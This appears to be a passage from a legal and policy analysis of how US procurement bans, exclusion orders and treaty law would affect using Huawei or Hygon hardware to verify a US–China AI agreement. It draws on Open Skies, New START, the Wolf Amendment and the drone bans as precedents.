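Section 851 of the 2025 defence act stops the department from awarding contracts to a company that hires a lobbyist who also represents a Chinese company on the US blacklist. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist*, Washington lobbyists had to choose between Chinese clients and defence contractors, and all of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, left. Alibaba had been added to the blacklist in June and was already suing to get off it when it argued that the lobbying rule violated its freedom of speech.

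The Pentagon maintained that the lobbying rule was constitutional but agreed to a temporary arrangement while the court considered this. Judge Eumi Lee ordered the arrangement on 5 July. The instruction therefore waives the rule for Alibaba but requires contracting officers to treat it as a Chinese military company for every other purpose. On 26 October, Lee granted a preliminary injunction that continues the relief, but Alibaba stays on the list, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

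The case is therefore a weak precedent for buying Huawei hardware, but it does show that the department can change its instructions within days when a court requires it, and that officials can lift one effect of a listing while leaving the others in place. An exemption for verification could take the same form, but the instruction to contracting officers would need a legal basis, such as a waiver or a new statute.

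Taking Huawei off the list would be harder. A listed company can ask the department to reconsider by presenting evidence that the grounds were inadequate or that the circumstances behind the listing "no longer apply". Helping to verify an AI agreement would not end Huawei's affiliation with the industry ministry. A company can also sue. In 2021 a federal judge blocked restrictions on Xiaomi, a phone maker on an earlier list, after finding the government's evidence weak, and the department then removed Xiaomi. But judges upheld the listings of the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai in 2025, so Huawei would be unlikely to win easily.

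### Section 853: companies that supply Huawei

Section 853 of the 2025 defence act bars the Defense Department from buying semiconductors and related products from companies that knowingly provide such products to Huawei. The related products include chipmaking equipment and chip design tools. The ban appears to have taken effect in September 2025, and the Secretary of Defense can waive it.

The section has little effect on an agency that wants to buy one Kunpeng server, but it could cause more trouble for a jointly built root of trust. Suppose an American chipmaker agreed to supply a security chip that Huawei would mount on its servers, so that each side held some of the keys. Even with an export licence for the chip, the American company could lose its chip sales to the Defense Department, which may be worth far more than the verification work. It would probably want a waiver before signing.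 The agreement might also route the chips through an inspectorate, but this might not protect the chipmaker if it knew where they were going.

### The 2026 act and the 2027 bill

The 2026 defence act, Public Law 119-60, restricts some Chinese AI software but seems to contain no general ban on Chinese servers or processors. Section 1532 requires the Defense Department to keep AI developed by DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, off its systems. The ban also appears to cover AI from some other Chinese developers and to apply to contractors' work for the department. The Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing.

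The software ban could affect verification in a way that the hardware bans don't. Defence staff can read a signed report about a DeepSeek training run without using DeepSeek's AI, because the report only describes the software. But if they reran part of the training to check the report, they would be using the AI that the act tells the department to remove, so they should have a waiver for testing before they start.

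The 2027 defence bill could add to these bans. Congress usually finishes the annual act in December and has used recent ones to extend restrictions on Chinese technology, often through provisions added late in negotiations. An agency should check the final text before it buys hardware or agrees to borrow it long-term.

### How exclusion and removal orders work

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets officials ban a product or supplier that Congress has not named. The Act also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from the White House budget office, the General Services Administration and the departments and agencies responsible for security, justice, intelligence and commerce. Neither the State Department nor the Energy Department has a guaranteed seat, although either might run the verification programme.

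The process starts when the council finds that a source or product poses a supply-chain risk and recommends an order. The council notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to object. One of three officials then decides, depending on which agencies the order would bind:

- the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies
- the Secretary of Defense for the Defense Department and most national security systems
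- the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the systems that handle their most sensitive information.

An exclusion order stops agencies from buying the product, and a removal order requires them to remove it from their information systems. If all three officials issue matching orders, the ban covers the whole government. A supplier can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

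These orders can cover any information technology, so it wouldn't matter whether a Kunpeng server is telecommunications equipment or who fabricated a Hygon chip.

The Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order in September 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. The order applied to the intelligence agencies and their sensitive systems. No public order seems to name Huawei or Hygon, perhaps because Section 889 already restricts Huawei and few American agencies would want a Hygon server. Agencies can find public orders in SAM, but some orders may appear only in the documents for a particular contract.

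An agency can request an exception from the official who issued an exclusion order. The exception may cover one purchase, a class of purchases or a period of time. The agency must give a compelling justification and propose other ways to reduce the risk. The official can also rescind the order. An exception for an isolated test server should be fairly easy to justify, and the official deciding on it would already know the intelligence about the supplier.

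The instruction also describes a narrower Defense Department power. For national security systems, the Secretary of Defense or the head of a military service can exclude a risky supplier from a particular purchase, or tell a contractor not to use it. The official needs a recommendation based on an intelligence assessment and must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. If the official restricts disclosure of the reasons, no court can review the decision in a bid protest. An official who distrusted Chinese-rooted hardware could use this power to keep it out of a working verification system even after other officials had granted waivers.

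### What this means for the four arrangements

The Defense Department can't buy directly from Huawei without a waiver or an intelligence purpose. It can probably still buy a Hygon server through an American dealer, but only until 29 June 2027 if Sugon or Inspur built the server. Other agencies face the Section 5949 deadline, which comes almost six months later. The Energy Department could buy the same server after June 2027 and let defense engineers work on it, but if the Defense Department paid, a lawyer might object that Energy was only acting as its buyer.

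**Loan or gift to an agency.** Section 805 applies to contracts "for the procurement of goods, services, or technology" and doesn't use the word "obtain", so a free server from the Chinese government appears to fall outside it. Borrowing the server from the Chinese government would be safer than borrowing it from Huawei, because a loan agreement with Huawei would look more like a forbidden contract, especially if it included paid support. A removal order could still force the Defense Department to take a borrowed server off its systems.

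None of these rules forbids the Defense Department to receive a signed report from hardware that stays in China and check it with its own software. Since June 2026, the department has been barred from paying Huawei to check the reports, because that would be a service contract with a listed company. From June 2027, it will also be barred from buying Huawei's service through an American reseller.

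Section 805 has no equivalent of Part B, so a contractor can use Huawei hardware in its own laboratory without losing defence contracts under that section. An exclusion order, however, would bar contractors from using the product in work under a federal contract. Under the lobbying rule, a contractor involved in joint verification could also lose defence contracts if it hired a Washington firm to help it deal with Congress about the agreement and that firm also lobbied for Huawei. The rule protects a contractor that made reasonable inquiries and concluded that the firm did no such lobbying, and the department can waive the rule after notifying Congress.

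## Treaties, statutes and earlier exceptions for foreign inspection equipment

Congress can exempt verification equipment from a procurement ban by passing a statute. A treaty can do the same, but only if it takes effect in American law without further legislation. An agreement that the President makes alone almost certainly can't, although the President could carry out such an agreement with waiver powers that Congress has already granted. The United States and Russia have inspected each other's hardware under earlier agreements, but none of those agreements had to overcome a ban on a named supplier.

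### When a treaty overrides a statute

US customs charged a firm of New York merchants $21,936 in duty on sugar they imported from the Dominican Republic in August 1882. The merchants argued that an 1867 treaty with that country entitled their sugar to the same terms as Hawaiian sugar, which entered free. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). Justice Field wrote that the treaty didn't cover special deals like the one with Hawaii. He added that even if it had, the tariff law would have overridden it because Congress passed the law after the treaty.

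Field reasoned that the Constitution gives treaties and statutes equal rank, so if they conflict, "the one last in date will control the other". The rule applies only if the treaty is self-executing, meaning it needs no legislation to take effect. Section 889 became law in 2018 and Section 5949 in 2022, so a new self-executing treaty with China could override both for the equipment it covered.

In Whitney the statute came after the treaty, so Field's remarks about later treaties did not decide the case. Cook v. United States (1933) is a better authority. During Prohibition, the Coast Guard seized a British ship carrying liquor, at a distance from shore that a 1922 tariff act allowed but a 1924 treaty with Britain did not. The Supreme Court held that the treaty had displaced the act for British ships, and that Congress had not undone this by re-enacting the same provision in 1930, because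 it had not clearly expressed an intention to do so. Congress extends its restrictions on Chinese technology nearly every year, and under Cook a routine extension probably wouldn't cancel a verification treaty's permission to use that technology.

If Congress deliberately used the next defence act to bar agencies from using Huawei equipment to verify an agreement, the ban would prevail over an earlier treaty in American courts. The United States would still be bound by its promise to China, but China would have to complain through diplomatic channels.

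A treaty might also help without overriding a statute. Field wrote that courts try to read a treaty and a statute so as to give effect to both, if the language of each allows it. If a treaty obliged China to lend test servers to the Energy Department, a court might be more willing to hold that "obtain" in Section 889 doesn't cover a loan.

### Treaties that need legislation

A treaty is binding domestic law in the United States only if Congress implements it, or if the treaty conveys an intention to be self-executing and the Senate approves it on that basis. Many treaties are not self-executing. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States failed to tell 51 Mexican nationals convicted in state courts about their right to contact their consulate, and that they were entitled to a review of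 their cases. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas, relied on both the ruling and the memorandum, and the Supreme Court rejected both arguments.

The treaty's wording mattered in this case. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Chief Justice Roberts read this as a promise of future action by the political branches, which judges could not enforce. An AI treaty in which each party "undertakes to facilitate the exchange of verification equipment" would probably leave Section 889 in force. Negotiators would do better to write that a designated agency may acquire and operate the equipment listed in an annex despite any earlier restriction in national law. The Senate would also have to cooperate, and it has often declared that the treaties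 it approves are not self-executing.

A treaty could not fund the equipment by itself. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, and the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, closely guards its power over spending. An agency might be able to buy a few servers from its existing budget, but a permanent monitoring system would need new money, and the House could attach conditions to that money.

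Roberts noted that the President may still carry out a treaty that is not self-executing by other means consistent with the Constitution. One is to use powers that Congress has already delegated, such as the Director of National Intelligence's power to waive Section 889. The treaty would then supply much of the national security case for the waiver.

### Agreements the President makes alone

Presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The reference article *Executive Agreements* divides these into agreements made under an existing treaty, those that Congress approves or implements by ordinary legislation, and sole executive agreements, which rest only on the President's constitutional powers.

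A dispute over Canadian potatoes shows why a sole executive agreement is a weak basis for setting aside a statute. In 1948 the US government was buying surplus potatoes to support their price and didn't want imports from Canada to undermine the programme. LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc*, recounts that the State Department reached an agreement with the Canadian ambassador to restrict exports. When the government later sued an importer, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce the agreement because it conflicted with an earlier act of Congress. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1955 on other grounds. According to *Executive Agreements*, the Court has never definitively settled whether a sole executive agreement can override an earlier statute, but the prevailing view is that it can't in any area where Congress has power to legislate.

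In the Medellín case, Roberts used a scale of presidential power that Justice Jackson devised in 1952. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against the will of Congress. If a President promised Beijing that the Energy Department would buy Kunpeng servers, and relied only on that promise, the purchase would fall at the lowest level because it would go against Section 889.

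The President could argue that inspecting a rival's computers is part of foreign affairs. Courts have given effect to some sole executive agreements. Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements* describes how one that accompanied US recognition of the Soviet government prevailed over state law. But the procurement bans are federal law, and in Medellín the Supreme Court described the agreements it had upheld for settling financial claims as a narrow category.

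A sole executive agreement would be much safer if officials carried it out entirely through existing waivers and licences, because the President would then be acting with authority from Congress, where his power is strongest on Jackson's scale. But the agreement could promise only what those powers allow, and a later official could withdraw the waivers.

### The form of a US–China agreement

So far Washington and Beijing have chosen forms of cooperation that would not override any existing law. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments. The channel was not yet operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

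Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks included it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An oral understanding has no effect on Section 889. It also gives an official little to cite when requesting a waiver, since there is nothing yet to verify.

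A binding agreement to limit AI training runs would probably need more than the President's signature. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, the President may not commit the country to limit its armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation. Nobody has settled whether AI computing power counts as an armament. Even if it does not, a President who wanted the agreement to last would have good reason to seek approval from Congress.

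A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend. Congress can instead approve an agreement through a bill or joint resolution, which must pass both houses and usually needs 60 Senate votes to end debate. It used this method in 1972 to approve the first US–Soviet limits on long-range missiles. The method suits procurement exceptions particularly well because the measure that approves the agreement can also amend the bans. This would avoid any dispute over whether the agreement is self-executing and would give the House a vote.

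Neither route looks likely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump recently said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. For the next few years, early technical work is more likely to proceed under an informal arrangement, with waivers where the law requires them.

### Russian aircraft over the United States

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. After it took effect in 2002, Russian crews flew Russian aircraft with Russian cameras over the United States. The aircraft remained Russian property and the US government bought nothing, so procurement law did not apply.

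The Open Skies treaty relied on physical limits and joint inspection to make the equipment acceptable. Cameras could show detail no finer than 30 centimetres on the ground, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres. On the way to and from the observation area, the sensors had to be blocked by covers that the crew could not remove from inside the aircraft. The aircraft could not carry equipment for collecting other electronic signals. Before a new type of aircraft could fly, experts from the member states examined it, and every state had to consent. In September 2018, 72 experts went to an air base near Moscow to inspect Russia's new Tu-214, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights*.

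Negotiators on AI could copy the treaty's requirement that sensors be commercially available to all members. If every chip that signed reports had to be on open sale to both countries, American engineers could buy copies at random instead of accepting samples that China had selected. Current US law would make those purchases difficult.

The treaty also allowed the observed country to supply the aircraft and its sensors. The visiting team would then depend on its rival's equipment for its evidence, much as an American verifier would depend on Chinese chips. But inspectors can measure a camera's resolution by photographing a target of known size, while no comparable test shows that a chip will never sign a false report.

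Congress couldn't easily forbid flights that the treaty required, so members tried to restrict funding for certifying new Russian sensors. In 2014 a House committee wanted to block that funding until senior officials certified, among other things, that Russia was "no longer illegally occupying Ukrainian territory" (The Washington Times, 2014). Lawmakers eventually settled for a report on the security risks of any Russian upgrade.

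Two years later Russia asked to use digital cameras on an older aircraft, the Tu-154. Critics thought this would give Russia more precise intelligence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) notes that others replied that the benefit was small because every member could buy the pictures from any flight. Washington approved the cameras in June 2016, and Russia used them over the United States in April 2017.

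The Tu-214 carried a camera that members had already approved, but on 11 September 2018 the American delegation refused to sign the certification. It was the only one of 23 delegations to refuse, and it gave no reason. A week later, a State Department official told senators that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The United States certified the aircraft on 24 September (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*). A verification agreement that required unanimous approval of every new chip or firmware version could face similar delays, and firmware changes far more often than aircraft do.

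The dispute came weeks after Trump signed the 2019 defence act, which also contains Section 889. The War Zone reported that the act barred spending on certifying the Tu-214 until the administration met certain conditions. Reif describes narrower terms that restricted money for an American camera upgrade and for carrying out some decisions of the treaty's commission. A correction to Meduza's *White House defunds U.S. cooperation with Russia* (2018) is closer to Reif's account. The certification doesn't show which account is right, because it came a week before the new fiscal year began.

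The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. If an exception to Section 889 existed only in a treaty, it would end when a President withdrew from that treaty. An agency that still had Huawei servers in its laboratory would then need a waiver or a statute to buy Huawei replacements.

### A Russian plutonium detector and New START inspections

The AVNG was a machine that checked whether a closed container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing secrets about the weapon the plutonium came from. VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it, and the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore took part. The machine measured neutrons and gamma rays from the container, compared the results with thresholds for the plutonium's presence, isotope mix and mass, and showed only red or green lights.

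An American inspector therefore faced a problem very similar to that of someone reading a signed report from a Huawei chip. A rival's weapons laboratory had built the instrument and might have rigged it to show a green light. The designers included a second, open mode, in which the machine displayed all its data while measuring plutonium that wasn't secret, so inspectors could compare the lights with the data. VNIIEF demonstrated both modes to a joint audience in Sarov in June 2009.

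The open mode is a good idea for chips too. Engineers could run a harmless training job whose details both sides know and check whether the report matches. A match wouldn't prove the report is reliable, because a rigged machine might detect the test and work correctly only while it runs, so inspectors would still need to examine the hardware and software.

The AVNG is a much weaker legal precedent. The legal obstacle was each country's secrecy law, which is why the machine hid its measurements. The laboratories worked under cooperation between the two governments, the machine stayed in Russia, and no treaty put it into service, so nobody had to decide whether a US agency could own one.

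Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty in force from 2011 until February 2026, Russian inspectors used their own equipment in the United States. It included neutron detectors for confirming that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. The host could examine the equipment on arrival to make sure that it had no functions unrelated to the inspection. No statute barred the Russian detectors, and the treaty, which the Senate had approved in December 2010, permitted them.

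If Chinese inspectors brought a signing device with a Huawei chip to an American data centre under similar terms, and kept ownership and control of it, Part A would probably not apply because no US agency would have obtained the device. Part B could still be a problem for the data centre's operator. New START inspectors mostly visited military bases, but American AI companies train their models in commercial data centres, and many of the operators have federal contracts. If the device stayed in place and the operator depended on it to show compliance, the government might say that the operator was using it.

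### Moon rocks and the Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has renewed in annual spending laws since 2011, is closer to the bans on Chinese technology. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or any Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically authorizes it. The amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so that office may need permission to help plan a verification programme with Chinese officials.

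The amendment exempts an activity if the agency, after consulting the FBI, certifies that it poses no risk of giving China technology or information with security or economic implications. The agency must also certify that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the US government has linked to human rights abuses. It must send Congress the certification at least 30 days before the activity, along with its purpose, participants, place and dates.

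In 2023, NASA used this exception to let researchers it funds apply for rock and soil that China's Chang'e-5 spacecraft had brought back from the Moon. China later lent some of the samples to Brown University and Stony Brook University. NASA's permission covered only the Chang'e-5 samples and left the general ban in place.

This is a useful model for lending Chinese property to an American laboratory, but because rocks have no firmware, it doesn't extend to hardware checks. The "no risk" standard would also be nearly impossible to meet for a joint test of a Hygon server, because American engineers would probably tell Hygon about the faults they found. Section 5949's test for waivers by agency heads would be a more realistic model.

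### How the drone bans treat testing

None of these precedents involved a ban like Section 889. Russia kept possession of its aircraft and detectors, the AVNG stayed in Russia, and the Wolf Amendment restricts cooperation by particular agencies.

The bans on Chinese drones are better models for an exception. Section 848 of the 2020 defence act barred the Defense Department from buying or operating Chinese-made drones, but exempted some testing, analysis and intelligence work. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended restrictions to the rest of the government, but lets several departments buy banned drones for purposes such as research, testing and cybersecurity if the purchase is in the national interest. Congress evidently accepted that agencies have to handle Chinese hardware to learn how to defend against it.

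That reasoning applies almost exactly to an agency that wants to find out whether a Kunpeng server can forge its reports, but not to one that wants to rely on those reports for years. There seems to be no American precedent for lasting reliance on a banned supplier's hardware.

### What a statutory exception would have to specify

The core of an exception could be one short sentence providing that, notwithstanding Sections 889 and 5949, a designated agency and its contractors may obtain, test and use listed verification equipment at approved sites. It would have to name every relevant statute, because lifting Section 889 alone would leave the Defense Department's separate bans and any exclusion order in force. Congress would also need to address export controls on Ascend chips, and imports by private laboratories, which the FCC's exemption for government use may not cover.

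The remaining terms would decide whether the exception was narrow enough to pass and broad enough to be useful:

| Term | A workable version | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing equipment for an agreement that is in force or under negotiation, with separate permission to rely on it once an agreement is in force | Use of a testing exception to build a permanent system |
| Equipment | Named models, a limit on numbers, and spare parts | Ordinary purchases of cheap Chinese servers |
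| Way of acquiring it | Purchase, loan or gift | Another dispute over "obtain" |
| Place | Approved laboratories, plus named data centres if an agreement puts Chinese devices there | Machines drifting into ordinary offices |
| Isolation | No connection to other networks during tests; for a working device, only fixed messages through a gateway that American staff control | Leaks of data and attacks on nearby computers |
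| Contractors | Laboratory operators, subcontractors, universities and data-centre operators, for this use only | Loss of unrelated federal contracts under Part B |
| Reports to Congress | Notice before the first machine arrives, then a yearly account of machines, faults and incidents, with a classified annex | Quiet expansion |
| Expiry | Five years for testing; for reliance, the life of the agreement and a year to remove the equipment | An exception that outlives its purpose, or one that ends while the agreement still requires the equipment |

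Congress has proposed similar controls before. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2810* (2017), a committee summary of that year's defence bill, describes a requirement for the Pentagon to send Congress a plan with the objectives of each Open Skies flight. The requirement included a seven-day wait and would have ended after five years. For verification equipment, a similarly short wait seems better than requiring Congress to approve each machine.

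Isolation rules need the most careful drafting. A test server can run without a network, but a device in use has to exchange messages with the verifier, so a ban on all connections would make it useless.

The exception should also state that it does not imply any limit on activities that were already lawful. Otherwise a lawyer could argue that existing law must have forbidden agencies to read reports from Huawei machines in China, because Congress had to permit it.

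### Whether Congress should enact one

Supporters of a statute could argue that an agency now needs separate waivers from different officials, under different tests and for different periods. A laboratory contractor may not hire a team for a five-year project if one missing waiver could put its main contract at risk. China might also hesitate to sign an agreement that the United States could stop carrying out whenever a waiver lapsed. A statute would also let Congress set the conditions itself instead of leaving them to the Director of National Intelligence.

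An opponent could fairly ask why Congress should act now, when no agreement exists, reading reports from China is mostly lawful, and waivers could cover a handful of test servers. Huawei would advertise any exception as a sign that the US government trusts its products. Other agencies and companies would ask for their own exceptions and might copy the wording.

Security is another objection, and it is much stronger for some uses than for others. A Huawei server in an isolated laboratory can collect little information beyond how Americans test it. A Chinese device in a working American data centre would be close to some of the most valuable software in the country. Open Skies members could share the pictures from every flight, but a hidden circuit would benefit only the side that planted it.

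Supporters of verification also have reason for caution, because Congress might amend a bill to add conditions unrelated to the hardware, as the House committee tried to do over Ukraine in 2014. A condition about Taiwan or trade could leave the agency with less freedom than it has under the waivers.

There is a good case for a narrow testing exception even without an agreement, because the drone bans already contain something similar and the results would help negotiators decide what to ask for. Permission to rely on Chinese chips long term should wait for the bill that approves an agreement, when Congress would know which chips it was accepting and what China had offered in return. Section 5949 takes effect on 23 December 2027, and Congress often passes its annual defence act in the second half of December, so a testing exception in that year's act might become law only days before the ban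 takes effect or shortly afterwards.
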